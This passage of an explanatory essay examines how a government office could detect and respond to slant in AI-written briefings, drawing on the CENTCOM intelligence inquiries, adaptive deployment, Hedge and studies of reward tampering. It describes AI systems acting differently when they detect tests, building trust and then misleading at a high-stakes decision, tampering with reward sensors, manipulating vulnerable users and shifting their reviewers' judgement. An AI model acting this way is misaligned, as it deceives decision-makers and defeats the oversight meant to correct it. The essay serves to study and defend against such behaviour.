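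Graders can also disagree. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts that a Claude model had already graded. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, had not done what the user asked. A reviewer of briefings could make the same mistake with a note that sounds balanced but ignores the reader's question. Axios reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

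Another approach is to ask readers whether they see a slant. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Readers' answers are a good guide to whether people will trust a model, but they measure slant less reliably, since a reader who shares a model's lean may well see it as neutral.

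The minister's office could write its own pairs of invented files. The two files in a pair might match in every detail, except that software cleared a backlog of appeals in one and a team of caseworkers cleared it in the other. An honest system should give the success the same prominence in both briefings. The office could run 1,300 such pairs in a few days, so sample size would no longer be the obstacle. But the system might recognise an invented file and behave differently, as METR feared Anthropic's model might in tests of its tendencies. A slant in the pairs would therefore be good evidence of a problem, but finding none would be weaker evidence that the real briefings are fair.

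Forecasts give the reviewer a firmer basis for comparison, because she can check them against what happened. If a briefing predicts that automatic sorting will clear a backlog by the summer, the office can ask the system to attach a probability and check the result in September. Suppose the system gives each of 100 automated projects an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and only 65 do. It has overstated their prospects by 15 points, and about 90 such forecasts would be enough to detect an error that large. The reviewer should do the same for projects run by people, since a system that overstates the prospects of every project isn't slanted towards automation. She should also record the direction of the errors, because the usual measures of forecasting accuracy penalise overestimates and underestimates alike, and can give a slanted system the same score as one whose errors have no consistent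 direction.

However, forecasts are slow to check, and the minister may cancel a project before anyone learns how it would have turned out. Checking forecasts also can't reveal an omission. For example, the note on the visa tool left out the caseworker's complaint but made no prediction to check.

The most direct comparison is with a draft that someone else writes from the same file without seeing the system's briefing. The reviewer scores both drafts without knowing which is which, and the average difference estimates the slant. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the subject but adds variation from the second writer. The standard deviation therefore falls only if the two sets of scores are correlated above one half, and it halves only if the correlation is about 0.9. If each independent draft took three hours, 325 of them would take one official about six months.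 A second AI system could write them in an afternoon, but models trained on much the same text may share a slant, and the difference would then be close to zero however large that slant was.

### Central Command's reporting on Islamic State

Two official inquiries have tried to detect a slant in a large set of human-written reports. In June 2014 the armed group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and two months later the United States began air strikes against the group. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American military operations in the Middle East, and its own intelligence directorate assessed how the war was going. The directorate was therefore also indirectly assessing the command's performance.

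In May 2015 one of the directorate's analysts complained that its leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. He alleged a diffuse failure, made up of many daily changes, large and small, whose cumulative effect was to mislead.

The first report came from a Republican task force in Congress, the House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016). For four campaigns in Iraq in 2014 and 2015, it compared the assessments that CENTCOM's leaders had approved with three things outside the leaders' control: the assessments of other US intelligence agencies, the judgements of the command's career analysts, and what happened afterwards. It found that the approved assessments were consistently more positive than the other agencies' and typically more optimistic than events warranted.

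The task force also looked for a pattern in the direction of the changes, much as an auditor does with a company's estimates. Analysts told it that leaders often cited reports from troops in the field as grounds for softening an assessment. Nobody it interviewed could give an example of such reports leading to a gloomier assessment.

The investigators' evidence had serious gaps, though. The Defense Department gave them only some of the documents they requested, and these were not a random sample. They interviewed just five of the command's analysts, besides speaking to the original complainant by phone, and four others declined to take part. They blamed the command's leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) pointed out that they did not suggest the White House had tried to manipulate the intelligence.

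The Defense Department's own watchdog had far more material. For the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and searched more than 17 million files. They also took a random sample of 140 of the 1,301 intelligence products in four regular series, and compared the first draft with the final version. This was possible for 137 of them. They then counted the changes that made either side look stronger or weaker:

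| What the investigators compared | Changes that made the war look better | Changes that made it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Individual edits about Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Individual edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |
| Overall tone of a product on Islamic State | 5 | 9 |
| Overall tone of a product on Iraqi forces | 8 | 6 |

The first row leans two to one in the direction the analysts alleged, but the investigators did not find the difference statistically significant at their chosen 90 per cent confidence level. They found only the third row significant, and it leans the other way. They concluded that the directorate's leaders had not distorted intelligence systematically or intentionally.

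These results depend heavily on the choice of test. If each change were an independent toss of a fair coin, the chance of 30 or more out of 45 edits making Islamic State look weaker would be only about 2 per cent, and the chance of nine or more out of 14 products changing tone the other way would be 21 per cent. By that calculation, the first row is the notable one. The investigators used a different test, which took account of the types of product and the many products that had no changes. There is good reason to distrust the 2 per cent figure, because the 45 edits came from at most 32 products, and one editor rewriting one product could account for several of them.

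The sample was also small. Even if all 45 edits had been independent, the investigators could have reliably detected a slant only if at least about seven in ten such edits leaned one way in the long run. Finding no significant slant in 45 edits is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The two inquiries differed mainly because they compared different things. The Inspector General's investigators measured how the sampled texts changed between first and last drafts, so they could not measure a lean already in the first draft. There may well have been one, because the investigators believed that some analysts had censored their own work to suit what they thought their leaders wanted. The investigators also left out material that editors added later, since they couldn't tell whether it reflected new intelligence.

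The task force's comparison could detect self-censorship because it measured finished assessments against an outside standard. But an honest difference of view could also show up as a slant. The head of the directorate often said that the command had reports from the field that the Defense Intelligence Agency didn't see. If those reports were accurate, the command may sometimes have been more positive because it knew more. The city of Ramadi fell to Islamic State in May 2015, shortly after the command had publicly described the group as losing ground. That counts against this explanation, but it is only a single event.

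The inquiries also tried to establish different things. "More optimistic than other agencies" is a claim about the products, while "systematic or intentional distortion" is a claim about what the leaders did to them, and the first can be true without the second. The Inspector General's interviews support this reading. Some senior officials outside the command saw no real difference from other agencies' work, while others found the command's work somewhat more positive. One official placed most of it within the feasible range but probably at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum". When the question of who bore the burden of proof came up at the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Inspector General Report* (2017) hearing, the acting Inspector General, Glenn Fine, said his office had not applied one.

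For the minister's office, the task force's kind of comparison is more useful. An AI system's slant would probably be in its first draft, so comparing that draft with the version an official approved would show only the official's changes. Comparing it with an independent draft written from the same file would reveal the slant, and would avoid the task force's difficulty because both writers would have the same information. The office should also keep every version. Staff at Central Command had deleted some drafts to free storage space, and the investigators had to piece together much of the editing history from emails.

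The office would also lack anyone in the position of the analysts who raised the alarm at Central Command. Almost half of the analysts who gave investigators an opinion thought the intelligence was being skewed in some way, and they thought so because they had seen their own sentences change. If an AI system writes the first draft, nobody has an earlier version to compare it with.

### Reasons to doubt an alarm

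If 55 per cent of briefings lean "for", that might mean only that automated services had a good year. A reviewer who tested against a fixed 50 per cent would then wrongly flag a fair system. Missing a real slant is more dangerous. In a bad year for automation, honest briefings might lean "for" only 45 per cent of the time, and a slanted system that stayed at 50 would look perfectly balanced.

More briefings don't help with this. The reviewer needs a baseline that changes with events, which paired files, forecasts and independent drafts provide. If the independent writer's drafts also lean "for" 55 per cent of the time, the most likely explanation is that the news was good. But this reassures her only if neither she nor the writer has come to share the system's view by reading its earlier briefings.

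Searching for a slant in many places also produces false alarms. If the office divides its briefings into 20 topics and tests each one at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest system has about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.99²⁰). In the Central Command investigation, the investigators tested each of the four rows in the table across the whole period and in five shorter periods, which makes 24 comparisons. At 90 per cent confidence, about two should appear significant by chance, and two did. Neither supported the allegation, but if one had, the analysts' supporters would probably have treated it as important evidence.

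The standard correction is to make each test stricter. With 20 topics, the office can allow each one a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, which keeps the overall rate at or below 1 per cent. Detecting a shift to 55 per cent then takes about 2,100 briefings per topic instead of 1,300. The office receives about 100 briefings a year on each topic, so collecting that many would take about 21 years.

Pooling all the topics can also make a slant harder to detect. Suppose the system leans "for" 55 per cent of the time on the one-fifth of its briefings that concern automated services, and is fair on the rest. The share leaning "for" across all the briefings is then 51 per cent, and the reviewer would need about 32,500 of them, or 16 years' worth, to detect the slant. If she had decided at the start to test only the briefings about automated services, she would need 1,300 of them, or a little over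 three years' worth. She would do better still with independent drafts on that subject.

So the office should write down where it expects a slant before it looks at any marks. When the writer is an AI system, automation and the system's own autonomy are obvious choices. If the reviewer notices a slant on another topic, she can test that suspicion on later briefings. She shouldn't count the briefings that gave her the idea, since she picked the topic because their marks looked odd.

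Even a well-founded alarm doesn't show that any person or system meant to mislead. The Inspector General's team had sworn testimony, millions of emails and the power to question the editors, yet for 31 of the 32 products with changes in tone, it couldn't establish from the documents why someone had made the change. In the minister's office, a reviewer would see the same excess of "for" marks whether the cause was an accident, such as an instruction to keep briefings positive, or a system that consistently served a goal of its own. The office can rule out some explanations by experiment, for example by removing the instruction and checking whether the slant disappears from new briefings. But if the slant is five points, that experiment needs about as many briefings as the original test.

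## Relying less on the system as evidence builds up

An office that notices too many "for" marks can change how it uses the system long before it knows the cause. It might keep using the system for notes on hospital waiting lists but ask an official to write the ones on automated appeals. If the excess grew, officials would take over more of the work, and if it disappeared, they could return the work to the system. This approach, called adaptive deployment, uses a capable but less trusted system while its record is good and moves work to a more trusted source as the record gets worse.

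*Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats* (Wen, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) found that, in programming tests, adjusting safeguards to a running estimate of a system's risk kept nearly all of its usefulness while making harm very rare. Briefings are harder to judge than programs, because nobody can run a briefing to see whether it fails. But the theory behind this approach is older than AI control and shows what an office would need to use it.

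### Dividing reliance between two advisers

Suppose an AI system and an official each write a briefing on every subject, and the minister reads one of the two. Afterwards the office learns how well each briefing would have served her and gives it a loss from 0 to 1, where 0 means relying on it would have done her no harm and 1 means it would have misled her as badly as a briefing can.

Learning theorists have a simple rule for this situation, called Hedge or multiplicative weights. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1, and after every subject the office works out

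new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss),

where e is about 2.718 and η (the Greek letter eta) sets how strongly the office reacts. An adviser's share of the reliance is its weight divided by the total of both weights. If the system's share is 70 per cent, the office gives the minister the system's briefing with a probability of 70 per cent.

For N advisers and T decisions, a good choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), where ln is the natural logarithm. With two advisers and 2,000 briefings, that is about 0.053, so even the worst possible briefing costs its author only about 5 per cent of its weight. Small differences still add up. If the system's average loss is 0.3 and the official's is 0.2, the system's share falls like this:

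| Time | System's share of the reliance |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 week | 45% |
| 5 weeks | 26% |
| 10 weeks | 11% |
| 20 weeks | 1.5% |

The office didn't know at the start which adviser was better, and Hedge limits what this ignorance can cost. As *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) sets out, the excess loss over the better adviser is at most

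√(T ln N / 2),

which is about 26 for the year's 2,000 briefings. In the example, the excess is only about 13, because the minister reads about 132 of the system's briefings and each costs her an extra 0.1 on average.

The proof follows the total weight. Whenever the office does badly, the total shrinks, but it can never fall below the weight of the better adviser. The office's loss therefore can't get far ahead of that adviser's. If L is the office's expected loss and L* is the better adviser's loss, the calculation gives

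L ≤ L* + (ln N) / η + ηT / 8.

Lowering η increases the middle term, which is the loss from reacting slowly, and reduces the last term, which is the loss from overreacting to luck. When η is 0.053, each term is about 13.

This guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) explains. The office needn't know whether the system is honest, careless or working against it. No other method has a worst-case guarantee that grows more slowly than √T, although some do much better in easier cases.

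### What the guarantee requires

Hedge needs two advisers who answer every question. If an independent draft takes three hours, 40 a week would take 120 hours, which is more than three officials' full-time work. That would use up much of the time the AI system was meant to save. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) studies the case where the decision-maker can consult only M of the N advisers each time. Its bound on the excess loss is proportional to √(N/M), so consulting one of the two advisers each time, rather than both, would halve the number of drafts and raise the bound by only about 40 per cent.

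The office also needs advisers who don't share a slant. Hedge guarantees only that the office will do nearly as well as the better of its two advisers. If the second adviser is another AI model with the same lean towards automation, the office could meet that guarantee and still mislead the minister all year. An official is a safer choice, unless she has spent the spring reading the system's briefings and may have picked up their slant.

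The true losses are even harder to get. An accurate briefing can lean "for", so a "for" mark isn't a loss. Someone other than the official has to judge both drafts against the file or against what happened later. If the office instead scored the system by how far its briefings differ from hers, her own loss would always be zero and she would win no matter what she wrote.

Perhaps that person needn't judge every pair. In simulations with 50,000 rounds of prediction, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) compared a method that saw every outcome with one that chose which outcomes to look up. The selective method did only slightly worse. This is encouraging for an office that can make only a few careful checks. But the outcomes the method looked up were always correct, while a check on a briefing might overlook the same thing the briefing left out.

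Even a correct check may come late. The office can't score a forecast about the summer until September, for example. Let k be the number of briefings written during the wait, much like the latency in Christiano's bound. A simple way to cope is to run k copies of Hedge in turn, so that each copy knows all its own past losses before it has to choose again. Each copy handles T/k briefings, and their bounds add up to √(kT ln N / 2), which is √k times the original:

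| Wait before the office learns a loss | Largest excess loss over 2,000 briefings |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 1 week | 170 |
| 3 months | 590 |
| 6 months | 830 |

An office that chose between its advisers by tossing a coin would have an excess of at most 1,000, so with a six-month wait the guarantee is of very little use.

Delay does less harm if the system isn't working against the office. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies the excess loss in adversarial problems, where losses can follow any pattern, but only adds to it in stochastic ones, where losses vary randomly around a steady average. A slant caused by an instruction to keep briefings positive would probably be closer to the stochastic kind. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separated the loss caused by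 delay from the ordinary loss incurred while learning. In its bounds for a related class of problems, the loss from delay grows with the square root of the total waiting time. A few slow checks therefore do much less harm than slow checks on everything, and an office would benefit from including some questions it can settle within days.

Finally, Hedge assumes that no single loss is much larger than the rest. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (2020) includes a version which implies that the guarantee becomes R times weaker if losses can be as high as R instead of 1. Suppose that 20 of the year's 2,000 briefings each matter 100 times as much as an ordinary one. The permitted excess is then about 2,600, compared with a maximum possible loss of 3,980 for the whole year. The office would do better to check those 20 separately and use Hedge for the rest.

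### Friends, enemies and reputation

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, studies the same problem from the adviser's side. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the decision-maker has to decide whether to trust the adviser without knowing which. In each round the adviser makes a report, the decision-maker acts on it, and the truth then comes out. A friend always tells the truth, so a single false report exposes an enemy.

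An enemy therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a while. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987), a paper on game theory in politics, explains that an enemy can gain future opportunities by behaving like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone "cashes in".

How much a decision-maker learns from a good record depends on what an enemy would have done. Suppose a minister thinks an adviser is 80 per cent likely to be a friend, and then receives four true reports. If she knows that an enemy would lie half the time, each true report doubles the odds that the adviser is a friend, and she ends up 98 per cent sure. If an enemy would tell the truth until an important decision came along, she learns nothing from the same four reports and should still be 80 per cent sure.

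Reputation does guarantee the decision-maker some benefit, because an enemy who wants to stay credible has to keep supplying accurate reports. If every decision is small and there are always more to come, an enemy may have to be useful for a long time to gain very little.

That protection weakens when some decisions matter much more than others. Suppose an enemy gains 1 by misleading the minister about a routine matter and 50 by misleading her about a ten-year contract. A lie about the routine matter would put the 50 at risk, so the enemy tells the truth until the contract comes up and then lies. In general, the enemy gains most by lying when one decision is worth more than everything its reputation could still bring. A long clean record can't rule this out, and it makes the eventual lie more effective because the minister has come to rely on the adviser.

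Intelligence services have used this tactic. During the Second World War the Germans captured part of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept its radios transmitting to Moscow. The early messages included accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would trust the network when a false report could do the most damage.

An office can reduce the temptation by keeping the stakes similar from one decision to the next, for example by splitting a ten-year contract into stages. A good record does not justify skipping the source check on a contract's final paper.

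Sobel's model fits briefings imperfectly, because a briefing can be slanted without containing a false report that could later be exposed. A later version by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque fits better. In it, the adviser's own information may be wrong, so even an honest adviser can make a mistaken report. The decision-maker therefore has to judge the adviser gradually, as a reviewer does with a running score.

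Sobel's enemy also plans ahead, which many slanted systems would not do. A system that leans towards automation because of its training text or instructions has no reason to hold back until the contract comes up, so its routine briefings are a fair guide to how it will write about the contract. Adaptive deployment should work better against this sort of slant than against a system that deliberately holds back.

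### When honest advisers start to distort

Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an honest adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims but might look biased. One example is a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but does not want to seem soft on communism. If he says what he thinks, the decision-maker will trust his advice on other subjects less. He may therefore say the opposite, even if he cares only about good policy.

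In the first round of Morris's model, advice in the suspected direction always lowers an adviser's reputation, even when it turns out to be right. If honest advisers care enough about future influence, they avoid such advice so consistently that the decision-maker learns nothing from anyone. Morris also finds that judging advisers on their record makes biased advisers restrain themselves and helps the decision-maker tell them from honest ones. These benefits outweigh the damage in some circumstances but not in others.

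Even if an AI system doesn't care about its influence, its developers presumably want to keep the customer. If the office took work away whenever too many briefings leaned "for", the developers might adjust the system until it leaned "for" less often. In a good year for automated services, the minister would then hear too little of the good news. The office would avoid this by judging the system against independent drafts rather than a fixed share of "for" marks.

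### Nineteen weeks or four years

Adaptive deployment helps with a decision only if the evidence arrives before the decision is made. Wald's sequential test needed about 760 reviewed briefings on average to catch a system that leaned "for" 55 per cent of the time. An office that receives 40 briefings a week would need about 19 weeks if it reviewed them all, and nearly four years if it reviewed one in ten.

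Real budgets and contracts vary a great deal, so take two invented ones. The minister's office spends 13 weeks preparing its annual budget, and it signs a contract for automated appeals a year after the first briefing on the subject. The slant begins when the work does:

| | Budget (decided in week 13) | Contract (signed in week 52) |
|---|---|---|
| The office reviews every briefing | Alarm comes 6 weeks too late | Alarm comes 33 weeks before signing |
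| The office reviews one in ten | Alarm comes more than 3 years too late | Alarm comes more than 2½ years too late |

The office has more than seven months to get an independent account of automated appeals before it signs the contract if it reviews every briefing. If it reviews only one in ten, it will have settled at least three annual budgets before the alarm, and any option for the department to leave the contract after two years will have passed.

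The wait would be longer than 19 weeks if the system slants only its briefings on automated services. If those are a fifth of the total, the office gets eight a week and needs 95 weeks to collect 760. The alarm would then come too late for the contract even if the office reviewed every briefing. Both waits are averages, so an unlucky office would wait longer.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

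An office needn't wait for conclusive evidence, however, because it can take small steps on weak evidence and larger ones later. The reviewer's running score gives a natural way to do this, because Ville's result limits the chance that an honest system ever reaches a given score. The office could write down a schedule in advance:

| When the score reaches | Officials take over | Chance that an honest system ever gets there | Average time for a system that leans "for" 55 per cent of the time |
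|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Half of the briefings | At most 1 in 3 | 6 weeks |
| 10 | Three-quarters | At most 1 in 10 | 12 weeks |
| 100 | All of them | At most 1 in 100 | 23 weeks |

On average, the first two steps come before the budget decision in week 13, but conclusive evidence does not arrive by then. A slanted system produces one extra "for" briefing in every 20. Under this schedule, the minister would read about 23 of these extra briefings before the office took away all the system's work. She would read about 46 if the office did nothing until the score reached 100, and about 100 in a year if nobody acted.

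The times in the table assume that the system keeps drafting every briefing, including those the minister no longer reads. If it drafted only half as many, the reviewer would have half as much new evidence each week, just when she had begun to suspect something. Extra AI drafts cost little, so the office can keep producing them for the reviewer to mark.

The fallback is the expensive part. Writing half of the briefings themselves would take officials 60 hours a week, and up to one in three honest systems would cause this expense at some point. An honest system's score tends to fall again, so the office could usually return the work to the system eventually. It could also start with a cheaper step, such as moving only the briefings on automated services. But it can't take these steps if it has dismissed the people who used to write its briefings. It would have to keep a few of them writing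 briefings during the years when the system's record looked perfect.

An office that reviews only one briefing in ten would take the schedule's first step after more than a year, too late for either decision. It could limit the damage by starting cautiously, for instance by having officials write every briefing on automation until the system had built up a record on other subjects. That wouldn't expose a slant confined to automation, but it would keep it from reaching the minister.

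The office can take these steps without showing that the system meant to mislead. The Inspector General's team could seldom tell from the documents why someone at Central Command had changed a product's tone. If the schedule depended on finding a motive, the office might never take the first step. It would be unfair to take away half of a person's work on evidence that one honest colleague in three might produce, but an office can do this to software with much less worry. It can also respond in the same way whether the slant comes from a badly worded instruction or a hidden aim, and look for the cause afterwards.

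Someone still has to give the order for each step. By the sixth week, the minister and her officials will have read more than 200 of the system's briefings, and they may no longer see any reason to rely on it less.

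## When the reviewers' own judgement shifts with the briefings

Reviewer drift is a gradual change in a reviewer's sense of what is neutral. Slanted briefings may cause it, because a reviewer has to read them to look for the slant. By December she may call a briefing balanced that she would have marked "for" in January. An auditor doesn't face this problem when a system takes 50p from each of thousands of expense claims, because the thefts don't alter her judgement. She can test a claim in December exactly as she did in January, and the 50p will still be missing.

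Most diffuse failures don't affect the judgement used to detect them, so someone who keeps collecting evidence will eventually catch them. But if slanted briefings shift the reviewers' own judgement, more evidence of the same kind may not help, because the reviewers will assess it with that same shifted judgement.

Christiano's low-stakes setting excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt the process that trains them. Retraining should correct any system that tries to corrupt it, but this assumes that the new ratings are as good as the old ones. If the briefings slowly shift the raters' judgement, each week's ratings are only slightly worse than those of the week before, and nobody sees a reason to stop using them. After two years, the developers may be correcting the system towards a standard that its own briefings helped to set.

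### How much a drifting reviewer misses

Two calculations show how large the effect could be. They are illustrations with made-up figures, not findings about real reviewers.

Suppose reviewers score each briefing from 0 to 100 for how far it leans towards automation, and the system's slant is s points. Reading the briefings has moved the reviewers' sense of neutral by a share λ (the Greek letter lambda) of that slant. They now see a slant of only

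s − λs = (1 − λ)s.

The number of briefings they need is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the slant they can see, so drift multiplies it by

1 / (1 − λ)².

For the earlier example of a 2-point slant, which took about 1,300 briefings to detect, the office now needs:

| Share of the slant that reviewers absorb (λ) | Briefings to review | Time at 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 8 months |
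| A quarter | 2,300 | 14 months |
| Half | 5,200 | just over 2½ years |
| Nine-tenths | 130,000 | 65 years |
| All | No number is enough | Never |

A little drift in the reviewers' judgement makes the slant only slightly harder to detect, but reviewers who absorb nine-tenths of it need a hundred times as many briefings to detect it. If they absorb all of it, a slanted system gets the same average score as an honest one, and every further briefing seems to confirm that the system is fair.

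### A slant that grows slowly

The other calculation adds time. Suppose the slant grows by g points a week, and each week the reviewers' sense of neutral closes a share k of the gap between itself and the briefings. (This k is a speed of drift, not the latency in Christiano's bound.) If v is the gap the reviewers can see, then

next week's v = (1 − k)v + g.

The gap stops changing when the drift removes as much as the growth adds, which happens when kv = g, or

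v = g / k.

The slant itself never stops growing. With g at 0.1 points and k at 0.1, the gap settles at 1 point:

| Week | Actual slant | How far neutral has moved | Slant that reviewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

A reviewer who didn't drift would probably detect this slant after about 37 weeks, when it had reached 3.7 points. The drifting reviewers would need nearly three years. By then the slant would be about 15 points, but they would report it as 1 point. So aggregate monitoring still detects the slant here, but very late, and it makes the slant look trivial.

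Reviewers are more likely to notice a sudden slant at first, because their sense of neutral hasn't yet shifted. But the evidence fades as they get used to the slant. If their judgement drifts at the same speed, even the best possible weighting of early and late scores would reliably catch only jumps of about 5 points or more.

Retraining can slow the damage. If the developers also retrain the system each week to remove half of the slant that reviewers can see, the slant after 100 weeks is about 1.8 points instead of 10, though it is still growing. It would level off at 0.2 points if the reviewers' judgement didn't drift at all. An office can therefore tolerate slow corruption for a long time if its developers correct the system much faster than its reviewers drift. Developers who retrain it only every few months probably wouldn't correct it fast enough.

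### Feedback that a system can influence

AI researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score, or reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separated the reward a system observes from the reward it ought to get. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reward. For each situation s,

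observed reward = C_s(true reward),

where C_s, the corruption function, describes how that situation distorts the score. In the minister's office, a reviewer's drift plays the part of C_s.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if the corruption can take any form, no way of learning is reliable. Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward of a situation is 0.8 in one world, it is 0.2 in the other, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The system therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the worst case, any method does at least half as badly as the worst method possible.

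The office example also has two versions that produce the same marks. Either the system is fair and the reviewers are accurate, or the system is slanted and the reviewers' judgement has shifted by exactly the same amount. Both versions produce about 1,000 "for" marks in 2,000 briefings, so the marks can't be used to tell which is real. This case is the bottom row of the table for λ.

The same researchers also showed that, to escape, a learner needs to see the reward of a situation from somewhere else, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen what she thinks of its shower. The learner can work out the true reward if it observes each situation from at least one place known to be safe. Otherwise, if at most q places are corrupt, it needs to observe each situation from more than 2q places, so that the accurate ones always outnumber the corrupt ones. With two bad reviewers, for example,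 the office would need five reviewers in total.

The vote works only if most reviewers' judgement hasn't shifted. Everitt and colleagues say this is a natural assumption about faulty sensors, but suggest that mistaken human evaluations need a different analysis. Five officials who have read the same briefings since spring may all have shifted, and a vote would then only make their shared error look more authoritative. A check unaffected by the briefings is more useful to the office than a larger panel.

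They also suggest that a system choose at random among the situations with high observed rewards instead of always going for the highest. Under some simplifying conditions, this limits the average loss to about 6 per cent of the maximum if one situation in a thousand is corrupt, and to 75 per cent if a quarter are. An office could likewise choose at random among several drafts that its reviewers found acceptable. That would dilute the effect of a few drafts whose slant a reviewer had missed, but it wouldn't help much if her sense of what is neutral had shifted for all of them.

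### Drift that cancels and drift that doesn't

Some drift doesn't harm comparisons. If a reviewer becomes more generous over the year and adds five points to everything, the better of two drafts still gets the higher score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a training method on this idea. The system takes one action, but the supervisor rates another, drawn separately. If the action taken distorts the supervisor's ratings by the same amount whatever she is rating, the distortion doesn't favour that action, and on average it has no effect on training.

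The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where a system could raise its own score by interfering with the objects that recorded its feedback. A standard system did so in 78 per cent of episodes. Systems trained with two versions of the new method did so in 6 and 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a system that had nothing to gain by it. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but the difference is very large.

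However, a drift towards automation raises the reviewer's opinion of drafts that lean "for" and lowers her opinion of the rest. Uesato and colleagues say that their guarantee fails if an action can raise ratings specifically for actions like itself, and a slanted briefing may do this.

The office can partly avoid this by asking reviewers which of two drafts leans further towards automation, instead of which is fairer. A reviewer who has come to see a lean of 5 points as neutral will judge a draft with that lean to be the fairer one, but she should still see which draft leans further, because her shifted standard affects her view of both equally. A simple shift in her standard therefore doesn't change the difference she finds between the system's draft and an independent one. But she will miss that difference if she has stopped noticing the things that make a draft lean. For example, if she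 no longer thinks that complaints about refusals matter, she will give the same score to a note that mentions them and a note that doesn't.

### Whose judgement should count

All this assumes the January reviewer was right and the December reviewer is wrong. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the minister may have learned something true about automated services.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised this difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's standards for evaluating things can change over time, and the AI system's actions can change them. They define the system as having influenced someone if that person's standards develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

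One of their examples concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up these ratings as Bob gives them gets a positive total from the third theory onward, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, which is a great success when judged by his ratings.

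Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement a system should serve. All eight had flaws. Five of them translate easily to the minister:

| The system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her view at the time of each briefing | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her view at the end of the year | Her objections in January count for nothing |
| Her view before the system arrived | It holds her to opinions she has good reason to give up |
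| The view she would have reached without it | It can't help her to reach a better one |
| Every view she might come to hold, acting only if all of them would prefer that to inaction | It may be unable to do anything |

They also explain why retraining might not solve the problem. If developers ask Bob for his preferences again next year, he may tell them that he likes conspiracy theories. A minister whose judgement had shifted would likewise sincerely give positive feedback on the briefings that changed her.

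Even if only a few people were easy to influence, the risk would not be much lower. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when these were only 2 per cent of users, and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a system that is fair to most readers is also fair to its overseers.

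Influence can run in a circle if the system also learns from its readers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled a group of people who each keep making their own measurements of some unknown quantity. They also consult an AI system that learns from all of them, and they treat its answer as independent evidence. Each person therefore counts their own opinion again when it comes back from the system. In the model, the group is certain to miss the truth if

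number of people × the system's trust in them × their trust in the system > 1,

where a trust of 1 means giving the other side's opinion as much weight as it claims to deserve. With 100 people, a trust just above 0.1 on each side is enough. An office with only four readers would need a trust above 0.5 on each side, but officials who read eight of the system's briefings a day might well have that.

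The mathematical model leaves out fact-checking and conversation between people, and Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how these would interact with the loop. They also looked at real conversations with chatbots and found that the diversity of what people wrote fell suddenly and stayed lower after the release of some new GPT models, but rose in other cases. Less varied messages aren't the same as false beliefs, so this is weaker evidence for the loop than the mathematics might suggest.

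*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system can go wrong either by holding to one fixed set of values or by following whatever its user currently seems to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers measure and govern AI systems' influence on how people form their preferences. The office has to measure this influence before it can govern it, and measuring it requires a baseline.

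### How far judges drift in practice

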